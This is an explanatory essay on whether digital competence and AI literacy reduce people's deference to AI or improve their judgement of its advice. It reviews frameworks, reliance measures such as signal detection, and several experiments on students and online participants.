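# Does digital competence change how much people defer to AI, or only how well they judge it?

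## Two effects that competence might have

Digital competence is the ability to find, judge, create and safely use digital information and tools. Researchers and governments now extend the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), especially chatbots and other systems that generate text. They often expect people with more digital competence to judge AI answers better and to depend on AI less, but a person could do either without the other.

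Suppose two travel agents each ask a chatbot how long a client's passport must stay valid after a trip to a certain country. Both get the same fluent answer of three months, but the correct answer is six. Both agents know that AI makes mistakes. One passes the chatbot's answer on to the client, while the other instead uses the six months she remembers from an earlier booking.

Both of them knew that chatbots make mistakes, so it isn't obvious that knowing this changed anything here. The better result has two possible explanations. She may have noticed something wrong with this answer, such as its failure to name an official source, or she may seldom take a chatbot's word for anything. We can't tell which from a single wrong answer, because she would reject it either way. We would also need to see how she responds to correct answers. If she mostly rejects those too, she is just hard to persuade.

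Knowing that AI makes mistakes also cannot help her work out which answer is wrong, because it applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives. It is a reason to be somewhat more careful with all of them. To find the wrong one, she needs something more specific, such as knowledge of visa rules, a sense of which questions chatbots get wrong, or the habit of looking things up.

### Digital competence, AI literacy and AI fluency

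The European reference framework for digital competence is DigComp, which the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, first issued in 2013. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the fifth and current edition, *DigComp 3.0*, on 27 November 2025. *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025) keeps the definition of digital competence from a 2018 European recommendation, as the "confident, critical and responsible use of, and engagement with, digital technologies" in learning, work and society. It defines a competence as a combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes. It lists 21 competences, from searching for information to protecting devices, described in 362 statements at four levels of proficiency. Most of the statements relate to AI. Fifty mention it explicitly, and Cosgrove and Cachia label another 246 as implicitly relevant to it.

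One statement fits the travel agency almost exactly. Under "Evaluating information", at the intermediate level, people recognise that AI output may be inaccurate even when it seems plausible, and that the human user is responsible for checking it. In an annex, Cosgrove and Cachia break their statements down into learning outcomes and mark each one as knowledge, skill or attitude. They mark both halves of this statement as knowledge, and explain that "recognise" means recall and implies only surface-level awareness. Critically assessing whether a source is reliable is a separate outcome, marked as a skill, and seeing the benefits of caution is another, marked as an attitude. So a person can have all the knowledge the framework asks for about AI making errors and still have no skill at finding them, and both travel agents might be in that position.

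AI literacy is narrower and means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to evaluate what they produce. Published definitions usually include more. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, reviewed 150 documents and arrived at a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. They count digital literacy, meaning the ability to use computers, as a prerequisite, but not programming.

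The fifth of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies bears most directly on reliance. It is the ability to identify which problems AI handles well and which are harder for it, and to use this to decide when to turn to AI and when to human skill. That means judging kinds of task, whereas the travel agents had already decided to ask and needed to judge one answer. Knowledge about kinds of task also goes out of date. More than two years before the public release of ChatGPT, Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion or the transfer of knowledge. Someone who learned that list in 2020 and never revised it could be confidently wrong about when to use AI today.

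Newer definitions are just as broad. In June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission released the final version of an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. According to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*, the framework's definition covers attitudes as well as knowledge and skills. Pupils should know how AI works, judge critically what it produces, and use it in ethical, responsible and creative ways.

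AI fluency is practised skill in working with AI, such as refining a request or checking a result. Rogers and Carbonaro (2025) describe it as a "higher-order competency" that rests on literacy. Maya Raphael, a student who worked on an early project to define and measure fluency at Teachers College, Columbia University, quotes their description and points out that the field still lacks a reliable measure, which makes claims about fluency's effects hard to test.

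Digital competence, AI literacy and AI fluency overlap a good deal. Cosgrove and Cachia treat AI competence as intertwined with the rest of digital competence and as building on it. Long and Magerko include "collaborate effectively with AI" in literacy, where Rogers and Carbonaro would presumably count it as fluency. Some people probably don't progress neatly from digital competence to AI literacy and then to AI fluency. Someone can learn through daily practice to get polished text out of a chatbot while knowing little about where it fails, and someone who rarely uses a language model can still explain how it learns from data. A questionnaire that combines these abilities into one score may hide differences that matter for how people treat AI advice.

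The travel agents needed interpretive skill, the ability to judge how good a particular AI output is. This skill is measured by discrimination, which is how well a person separates correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

### Trust, deference, dependence and autonomy

Trust is an attitude, commonly defined as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to what an AI system does when the outcome is uncertain. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) use this definition in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* and distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A user can trust a poor system (overtrust) or distrust a good one (undertrust), and trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. More generally, calibration is the match between a person's confidence, in the AI or in herself, and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated person feels 90% sure of each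 answer in a batch, about nine in ten should be right.

Deference is a behaviour: how readily a person adopts AI advice, whether or not it is correct. It often follows trust, but not always. A clerk with a heavy caseload may accept a suggestion he doesn't much trust, and a specialist may trust a system but use her own answer because she already knows it. Writers on the subject easily confuse deference with trust. Haritz and colleagues, for example, call excessive trust "automation bias", a term better kept for the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement.

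Deference can be good or bad, depending on whether the advice is correct. Researchers call accepting incorrect advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Looking an answer up is one way to find out whether to accept or reject the advice, but it improves discrimination between correct and incorrect advice only if the person then acts on what she finds.

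AI dependence is a felt need for AI support, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. It differs from deference and from how often someone uses AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) describes two students who hand in the same research paper. One used AI to verify citations, check whether a drafted paragraph was coherent and challenge claims she was unsure of. The other began by prompting the AI and built the paper's whole intellectual framework on its output. The two might have opened the chatbot equally often, but that count would not show how much of its output each accepted without examining it, or how lost each would feel without it.

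Autonomy has several meanings here. Psychologists mean the experience of acting by one's own choice. Philosophers mean the capacity to govern one's own judgements and actions, and they disagree about when taking advice is compatible with it. Cosgrove and Cachia mean carrying out digital tasks without guidance from another person. By that standard, someone who completes every task with a chatbot and no human help, accepting whatever it produces, could count as autonomous. Deferring less to AI therefore does not necessarily make a person more autonomous in any of these senses.

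### Four possible results

The hypothesis is that competence improves how well people use AI but doesn't change how much they defer to it. To test this, researchers could show the same mix of correct and wrong AI answers to people with more and less competence, or to people they have taught and people they haven't, and record which answers each person accepts. If the hypothesis is right, the more competent people will accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but about the same number overall. The hypothesis is wrong if competence doesn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, or if it raises or lowers the number they accept. That number could well rise among people who used to reject AI advice because they were unfamiliar with AI.

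The numbers below are invented to illustrate how more competence might change a person's choices. She sees 100 AI answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong. A good choice is accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. Discrimination here is the share of correct answers she accepts minus the share of wrong answers she accepts, though researchers have several formulas for it.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Good choices |
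| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Better discrimination, same deference | 48 | 22 | 70 | 76 |
| Less deference, same discrimination | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 42 | 8 | 50 | 84 |
| Neither | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

When only deference falls, she accepts ten fewer wrong answers and ten fewer correct ones, so she makes as many good choices as before. The two changes cancel because half the answers are correct. General wariness does more harm as the AI gets more accurate. If 80 of the 100 answers were correct and she accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the even split, the same fall in deference would reduce her good choices from 72 to 60.

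Better discrimination alone also has a limit. She still accepts 70 answers when only 50 are correct, so at least 20 of the 70 must be wrong, however good her judgement becomes. If the hypothesis is right, competence can reduce overreliance but cannot remove it in people who start out accepting too many answers.

There is a serious argument for each of the four results. Hossain gives a theoretical reason to expect better discrimination with the same deference. On this view, AI literacy shapes how students rely on AI, while how much they rely on it depends on how useful they think it is, how well they expect to do with it and how much effort it saves. The travel agency case gives a reason to expect less deference without better discrimination. A general warning about mistakes applies equally to every answer, so a person who takes it seriously has reason to accept fewer answers but no better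 idea of which to reject.

Haritz and colleagues argue that people who have an accurate mental model of a system, including where it fails, have good grounds for deciding when to rely on it. People who start out trusting the system too much should then show both effects, finding more of its errors and accepting less of its output overall. The same understanding should raise deference among people who start out trusting it too little. Competence might change neither deference nor judgment if people acquire only surface knowledge that they can recite on a test but don't recall when a client is waiting.

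Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what "more competence" consists of and where people start. The answer also depends on what counts as unchanged deference. A small study that finds no clear drop in acceptance has not shown that deference stayed the same, because it may have had too few participants to detect a drop. To support the hypothesis, researchers have to state in advance the largest difference they would treat as no change, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

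The answer matters in practice because schools, employers and lawmakers already use literacy training as a remedy for overreliance. The school framework from the OECD and European Commission drew comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, and according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform it will feed into an AI literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international comparison of 15-year-olds. Cosgrove and Cachia cite surveys in which 42% of workers reported a gap in their AI skills in 2024 and only 15% had taken any AI training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations to see to their staff's AI literacy. Haritz and colleagues want teachers to make calibrated trust an explicit goal of lessons on machine learning. If such training helps people tell good AI advice from bad but doesn't change how much they defer to it, an employer who relies on trained staff to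 catch AI errors will still miss some, and will have to change other things, such as deadlines or the way the system presents its advice, to reduce the rest. If training only makes people warier, a school may record a fall in AI use as a success even though its pupils are no better at telling a sound answer from a false one.

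## Measuring judgement and deference separately

One response isn't enough to tell good judgement from general wariness, so researchers give each person many pieces of advice, some correct and some wrong, and record each response.

### Answer, advice, answer

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researcher knows the right answer and controls which advice is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a version with 400 online participants. Each answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o and was good half the time, and right answers earned a small bonus. On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% of the time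 after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had settled on the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. The 16-point gap came from following wrong advice and ignoring correct advice, but its size doesn't show how much came from each.

A first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice, shows whether the advice changed anything. Without it, a person whose final answer matches the AI's may have taken the advice or may have thought the same all along. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a trial of sceptical instructions, Peters and Scharlau had 131 people classify images alone and then again with AI advice in a later session. Their final answers matched the advice 77% of the time, but in about 60% of cases they had already given that answer in the first session. Measuring agreement alone would have made them look much more deferential than they were.

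Many researchers therefore count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Bo and colleagues dropped the rest, about one case in eight. When participants differ in skill, this method can make an expert look less deferential than a novice even if both respond in the same way to correct advice and to wrong advice. Suppose a novice and an expert each answer 20 questions with two options, and the AI is right on ten. The novice, who is right half the time, will disagree with the AI ten times, and the AI will be right in five of those cases. The expert, who is right 80% of the time, will also disagree ten times, but the AI will be right in only two. If both switch to correct advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time, the novice will switch in 50% of disagreements and the expert in 44%.

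Separate rates for correct and wrong advice avoid this problem. The basic measures are proportions:

- Overreliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice
- Underreliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice
- Appropriate reliance = (correct advice accepted + wrong advice rejected) / all advice

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) used these definitions in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, a programming experiment in Florida. Other studies define overreliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when someone gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice. On the logic questions, Bo and colleagues also count someone who swaps one wrong answer for another, because that person gained nothing from the AI and might have learned something by working on the question alone. Two studies can therefore report different overreliance rates for identical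 behaviour.

Numerical questions allow a person to accept advice in part. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who guesses 400 beans, sees the AI suggest 600 and settles on 500 has moved half way, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. To say how many people "relied" on the AI, researchers need a cut-off, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose. In the jar task, Bo and colleagues counted 80% of estimates as reliance when any weight above 0.01 qualified, 61% when people had to move more than half way, and 33% when they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

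The formula can also give extreme values when the advice lies close to the first guess. Bo and colleagues give the example of someone who moves from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of about −69. They left such values out of their analysis of the weights. The weight of advice also measures only deference. To measure judgement too, the researcher has to separate advice that was closer to the truth than the person's first guess from advice that was further away.

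Answering before seeing the advice probably makes people defer less. Bo and colleagues chose this design because paid participants who see the question and the advice together have little reason to think about the question, which can inflate overreliance. But many people ask a chatbot before they have thought about the problem, and the results may not apply to them.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of judgement and deference, which the overreliance rate alone can't separate. Researchers first used the theory for tasks such as finding a faint blip on a noisy radar screen. A radar operator can catch more real blips by getting better at telling them from noise, or just by raising the alarm more often.

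Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the person who receives it. Correct advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but some wrong advice will seem sounder than some correct advice. On a graph, these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, one for correct advice and one for wrong. The person accepts any advice that seems sound enough to pass her threshold.

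Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it this way and measures the distance in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve. A person who lowers their threshold accepts more advice of both kinds without getting any better at telling the two apart.

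Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but two acceptance rates are enough to estimate both numbers. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of incorrect advice that she accepts. F is then her overreliance rate, and 1 − H is her underreliance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are:

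d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means she accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. The second number, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses c to measure a person's general tendency to take AI advice, whatever its quality. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it.

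Here is an invented example in which three users each see ten correct and ten incorrect pieces of advice.

| | User A | User B | User C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice accepted | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| All advice accepted | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Appropriate reliance | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| d′ | 0 | 1.28 | 0 |
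| c | −0.52 | −0.64 | 0 |

A and B accept the same number of answers, but B judges better. C defers less than A but judges no better. B and C have the same overreliance rate, so if a trial reported only overreliance, a course that turned A into B would look as effective as one that turned A into C.

Although A and B both accept 14 answers, their values of c differ slightly. The function z stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so accepting nine correct answers instead of seven changes c more than accepting five wrong answers instead of seven. Someone with B's discrimination and A's c would accept about 13 of the 20 answers. Researchers testing whether competence leaves deference unchanged therefore have to decide beforehand whether to measure deference by the number of answers accepted or by c.

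Estimates from so few answers are also rough. If B had accepted one more wrong answer, her d′ would have dropped from 1.28 to 1.03. If she had accepted all ten correct answers, her d′ would have been infinite, because z(1) is infinite. Peters and Scharlau avoid this by adding 0.5 to every count, which would turn ten out of ten into 10.5 out of 11.

Some other summary scores mix judgement with deference. Bo and colleagues' "appropriate reliance ratio", H divided by F, is 1 for A and C and 1.8 for B. Another user, D, accepts five correct answers and one wrong one. Her d′ is 1.28, the same as B's, and like B she accepts correct advice 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice. But her ratio is 5 because she accepts less advice overall. The ratio can therefore rise when users become warier, even if they judge advice no better.

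A published d′ may measure something other than how well people tell correct advice from wrong. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, it measures how well people sorted the images, with or without help. The advice was right about 80% of the time, so someone who copied all of it would have had a d′ of roughly 1.7 without judging anything. The participants averaged 1.83. Peters and Scharlau therefore also calculated d′ separately for the images with correct advice and the images with wrong advice.

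### How much of the advice is wrong

Scores for appropriate reliance depend heavily on how much of the advice in the test is correct. Pitts and colleagues gave their students eight correct recommendations and six flawed ones. A student could have scored 57% by accepting every recommendation, or 43% by rejecting every one, without judging any of them. With six correct recommendations and eight flawed ones, those scores would have been reversed.

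The mix matters for the quality of people's final answers too. *Beyond AI advice* contains a formula for this. If p is the person's accuracy when she works alone and q is the AI's accuracy, then:

final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The first term covers questions that both get right. The second covers those that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, provided she rejects the advice. The third covers those that she gets wrong and the AI gets right, provided she accepts it. Suppose that users A, B and C would each get 70% right alone, and that they keep the acceptance rates from the example whenever they disagree with the AI. Their final accuracy would be:

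| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User A | 84% | 70% | 56% |
| User B | 91% | 78% | 66% |
| User C | 80% | 70% | 60% |

B does best throughout. A's greater deference helps her when the AI is better than she is and hurts her when it is worse. With the worst AI, even B would do better alone, because she still accepts half of the wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* reaches the same general conclusion, that a neutral c is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and a negative c is best when the AI is more accurate.

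In practice, people's acceptance rates may change with how often they meet errors. Someone who keeps finding errors may raise her threshold for accepting advice, and someone who almost never finds one has good reason to lower it. Bo and colleagues made half of the advice bad to see how people react to both kinds, and they warn that their setup does not reflect GPT-4o's actual accuracy. A value of c from such a test may be a poor guide to the same person's threshold at work, where perhaps one answer in fifty is wrong.

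In a more realistic test, the AI might make one error in fifty answers. A person who sees 100 answers then meets only two errors, so her F can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Peters and Scharlau had a milder version of this problem, with about four correct pieces of advice for each wrong one, and used a statistical model that allows for the greater uncertainty about how people respond to wrong advice. Researchers who want to study rare errors mostly have to recruit many more people or test each person for much longer.

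All of these measures suit advice that a person takes or leaves as a whole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that conversations with chatbots often don't work that way. A user may accept the chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, or keep two paragraphs of a draft and rewrite the third. An early suggestion may also influence everything the user asks afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues propose extra measures, such as how much of the AI's text remains in the final version and whether the user opens its sources. These would help show how much the AI influenced the user and how much the user checked, but measuring judgement still requires a known right answer.

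Some experiments have no right answer, so they can show how many people followed an AI's advice but not whether they could tell good advice from bad. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Experts recommended the budget and an AI assistant argued against it, and by design neither side was correct.

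### Self-rated and tested competence

Researchers also need a measure of competence, and the easiest way to get one is to ask people to rate their own. In the Florida experiment, students rated themselves on four statements about AI, covering its basic principles, suitable uses in programming, risks and biases, and how to prompt it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes several longer questionnaires. One has 12 items on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. Another has 23 items and explicitly measures confidence in using AI that generates text.

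Any self-rating mixes what a person knows with how highly she thinks of her own knowledge. Two people who know the same amount may rate themselves differently because they compare themselves with different colleagues. Someone who never notices a chatbot's mistakes also has little reason to doubt her ability to spot them.

Some questionnaires deliberately include confidence. *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) covers AI self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can solve problems with AI and keep learning about it. When its developers analysed people's responses, the self-efficacy items grouped separately from the items on using, understanding and detecting AI. Researchers can therefore leave out the self-efficacy items, but people still rate themselves on the remaining items.

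Self-ratings of digital competence are a serious problem for studying deference because they can reflect confidence as well as knowledge, and confidence can affect deference by itself. A confident person may accept more AI advice because she expects to catch any errors, or less because she prefers her own answers. If people with high self-ratings accept more advice, the cause could be their knowledge or just their confidence.

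Objective tests use questions with right answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents one, AICOS. People with an academic degree averaged 31.0 points and people without one 26.9, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. Men scored slightly higher than women, at 29.7 against 28.1. The developers advise caution about these comparisons at this early stage. But if test scores do rise with education, a study that finds better judgement among high scorers has to rule out general education as the explanation.

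Self-ratings and tests don't agree well. *Beyond AI Literacy* finds only limited alignment in studies that used both, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also report a mismatch. According to the review, self-ratings are still useful for measuring how confident people are or what training they feel they need, but a high self-rating shouldn't be treated as proof of proficiency.

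A high score on a knowledge test doesn't guarantee skill at finding wrong answers either. To test the hypothesis, researchers still need to measure competence separately from the advice task. If they defined competence as a high d′ on that task, competent people would judge AI advice better by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

### A questionnaire about feeling dependent

Deference has its own questionnaire problem. Several studies of students' mental health measure AI dependence with a five-item scale that Morales-García, Sairitupa-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) present in *Development and validation of a scale for dependence on artificial intelligence*. They adapted it from criteria for compulsive behaviour and dependence in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and tried it on 528 medical students in Peru. Students choose one of five responses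 to each item, from "Completely false for me" to "Describes me perfectly". In paraphrase, the items are:

1. I feel unprotected without access to AI.
2. I worry about falling behind in my tasks or projects if I don't use AI.
3. I do all I can to keep up with AI, to impress people or stay relevant in my field.
4. I constantly need validation or feedback from AI to feel confident in my decisions.
5. I fear that AI might replace my skills or abilities.

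The average response ran from 2.44 for the first item to 2.80 for the fifth, a little below the middle of the scale. Some researchers add up the five responses, for a total between 5 and 25, and others average them. The scale's reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.87, so students who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. The item about fear of replacement fitted least well with the rest. Morales-García and colleagues found that the items form a single factor and work the same way for men and women. They did not compare the scores with anything the students did with AI.

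No item measures whether a student accepts AI answers, or whether the answers she accepts are correct, so we can't calculate H, F or even an overall acceptance rate from the scale. A student who pastes chatbot answers into her essays without worrying about it could score low. Another who hardly uses AI but expects it to take over diagnosis could agree strongly with the fifth item. The fourth item comes closest to measuring deference, but asking for feedback is different from accepting it. The student in Hossain's example who had AI challenge her claims might agree with that item while rejecting half of what the AI told her.

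Researchers describe the scale in different ways. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, say it measures perceived psychological dependence, not how often people use AI or whether they have a clinical problem. They also distinguish this dependence from automation bias. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* describes the same scale as a measure of reliance on AI for cognitive tasks and decisions, but the two items it quotes are about feeling unprotected and worrying about falling behind. Liu and colleagues' description fits these items better. Their measure of digital literacy is also a self-rating, so any link they find between literacy and dependence is between two things people report about themselves.

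Translation adds more doubt, because *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* used a Chinese version without a formal back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language to check for changes in meaning. The paper acknowledges that consistent responses in its sample can't show that the translation measures the same thing as the original.

Other questionnaires get closer to behaviour. A 22-item scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* includes statements about handing almost all academic tasks to AI and asking it for answers before thinking. But students still have to notice these habits and be willing to admit them. Pitts and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between how much their 50 students thought they overrelied on AI and how often they followed its flawed recommendations. Most of the variation in how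 often students followed those recommendations was therefore unexplained by their self-reports, even though they answered just after finishing the task.

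## Do people with more AI literacy defer less?

Studies of people's existing AI literacy have conflicting results. In one experiment, students who rated their literacy highly used an assistant's advice no better than other students did. In another, people with more literacy followed an AI more often, but a series of surveys found that people with more literacy were mostly less keen to use AI. None of the researchers taught participants AI literacy, so any differences they found could also come from something that goes along with it, such as education or experience with chatbots.

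### Misleading advice on Python problems

The Florida team that tested 50 students on programming problems also ran a larger experiment with 432 undergraduates in computing courses, reported in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026). Students had to say what each of 14 short pieces of Python code would output. A chatbot recommended an answer to every problem and explained its reasoning. As in the smaller experiment, eight of the recommendations were correct and six contained deliberate errors, such as a wrong loop condition. The team set the recommendations in advance so that every student saw the same ones. Students could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, answered them.

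On average, the students accepted about 13 of the 14 recommendations and rejected fewer than one of the six wrong ones. Their overreliance rate (wrong recommendations accepted) was 86.03%, and their underreliance rate (correct recommendations rejected) was 2.37%. Their appropriate reliance was 61.77%, less than five percentage points above the 57.1% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

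Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a d′ of about 0.90 and a c of about −1.53. The students could tell correct advice from wrong to some extent, but their threshold for accepting advice was so low that this ability helped them little. They would have scored about 67% with the same d′ and a neutral threshold.

The students were probably a little less deferential than these figures suggest. They didn't answer on their own before seeing the chatbot's advice, so those who worked out the right output themselves are counted as having accepted correct advice. This can't easily explain the 86%, though, because a student would have had to make the same mistake as the chatbot by coincidence.

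Group averages also hide differences between students. If every student had had the same 86% chance of accepting each wrong recommendation, luck alone would have given their overreliance rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 25.5, so some students probably caught far more errors than others. The averages would be almost the same if three in four students had accepted all 14 recommendations and each of the others had accepted 90% of the correct ones and 44% of the wrong ones. Three quarters of the class would then not have distinguished correct recommendations from wrong ones at all, while the rest would have had a d′ of about 1.4.

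Students' self-rated AI literacy was almost unrelated to how appropriately they relied on AI. The linear correlation was 0.03, with a plausible range of about −0.07 to 0.12 for the 432 students, so self-rated literacy accounts for at most 1 or 2% of the differences in appropriate reliance.

Appropriate reliance depends on both judgement and deference, and in this study either better judgement or lower deference would have raised the score. Students with better judgement would have rejected more of the wrong advice. Students who were merely warier would also have scored higher, because nearly everyone was accepting far too much. The lack of a correlation with AI literacy is therefore evidence that more literate students neither judged better nor deferred less. However, opposing effects could have cancelled out, for example if literate students judged slightly better but were readier to accept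 what the chatbot told them.

A correlation can also miss a curved relationship. Haritz and colleagues describe a pattern in research on trust in which novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge trust it about the right amount, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. Hardly any of the Florida students rejected good advice, so the sample seems to have lacked wary novices. But if the students who rated themselves highest included many overconfident heavy users, those users could have hidden a benefit of literacy among the others. All the students were also taking computing courses, and a more varied sample might have shown a stronger relationship.

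### Literacy and trust

After the task, students rated how much they trusted the assistant. Those who trusted it more had used its advice less well, with a correlation of −0.42, far stronger than any correlation involving literacy. More literate students trusted it slightly more (0.15). Pitts and colleagues also found that the link between trust and poor use of advice was stronger among more literate students. Each standard deviation of additional trust was associated with a score 3.6 points lower among students with below-average literacy and 5.7 points lower among those with above-average literacy.

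The table shows roughly what scores their model implies. "Lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Appropriate reliance | Lower trust | Higher trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower AI literacy | 65% | 57% |
| Higher AI literacy | 68% | 57% |

Among students with little trust in the assistant, those with more AI literacy scored about four percentage points higher, or around half a problem out of 14. Literacy made no difference among students who trusted it a lot.

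Pitts and colleagues suggest that students who strongly trust a system may stop checking what it tells them, even if they know about AI. That may be true, but the results in the table have a simpler explanation. A student who accepts every recommendation scores 57% however much she knows about AI, so literacy could affect scores only among students who rejected some of the advice. Students who strongly trusted the assistant apparently accepted nearly all of it.

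Students filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, when those who had caught the assistant making mistakes had good reason to trust it less. The same pattern would also appear if AI-literate students were quicker to lower their trust after catching an error, and in that case it would mean their trust was better calibrated. Researchers would have to measure trust before the task as well to tell these explanations apart.

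The result is also fairly weak statistically. Its p-value is 0.014, so if literacy made no difference to the link, a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about once in 70 experiments. Pitts and colleagues tested four traits in this way, and under the strictest common correction for four tests, the p-value would need to be 0.0125 or lower. Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, showed a similar pattern to literacy, but two self-ratings of programming ability showed no clear pattern. Adding literacy and its interaction with trust to a model based on trust alone raised the share of variation explained only from 17% to 19%.

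### Wanting to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied who wants to use AI in the first place. Across seven studies, they mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. In four polls, however, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at these more knowledgeable customers.

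These studies mainly tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and saw an example of a chatbot's writing. They then chose how they would use the chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right chose about half a point lower on average. The researchers also checked who would use the chatbot at all, in case more literate students only saw less opportunity to use its text unchanged. More literate students were also less likely to use the chatbot at all.

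In another study, by Tully and colleagues, 401 online workers took an AI literacy test, and those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months. To create the test, the researchers asked Claude and ChatGPT each to write a multiple-choice question for every one of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies, then picked the better question for each competency.

Careless answers could produce a result like that. Someone who clicks at random will get most of the test wrong and report a fair amount of AI use, when many people's honest answer would be "never". In the student study, 42% failed an attention check, although the result held when the researchers excluded them. The study of online workers had a better safeguard, a test of history, biology, geography and literature that random clickers would also fail. Controlling for those scores barely changed the link between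 AI literacy and AI use, so careless answers probably aren't the main explanation.

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because the measure of expertise includes the number of people with AI-related job titles and the amount of online programming activity in each country, while the receptivity data came from a separate opinion survey of the general public.

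The researchers attribute their results to some people seeing AI as magical. Someone who knows little about AI may assume that a program needs a sense of humour to predict how funny a joke is, and may feel some awe, while someone who knows that the program matches patterns in data is less impressed. In a survey of 1,006 people in the US, those with lower test scores were more likely to see AI as magical, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater preference for having AI do a task instead of a human. The preference did not come from a belief that AI was better. In a further survey of 1,000 people, those with lower scores thought AI less capable and feared it more, yet were still slightly more interested in using it.

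In their last study, Tully and colleagues varied the kind of task. People with lower AI literacy scores were again keener on AI for tasks associated with distinctly human qualities, such as having emotions or a sense of humour, but those with higher scores were keener on it for other tasks. People with more AI literacy therefore seem to choose different tasks for AI rather than oppose it in general, though these may or may not be the tasks it does well.

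None of this shows what people do with the answers AI gives them. Someone who rarely uses a chatbot could still believe whatever it tells her.

### Siding with an AI against experts

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people in the UK approved or rejected a flood budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant that argued against it, and then decided again. The assistant came in four versions, which differed in how warm they were and whether their explanations drew on the person's job and hobbies. Depending on the version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

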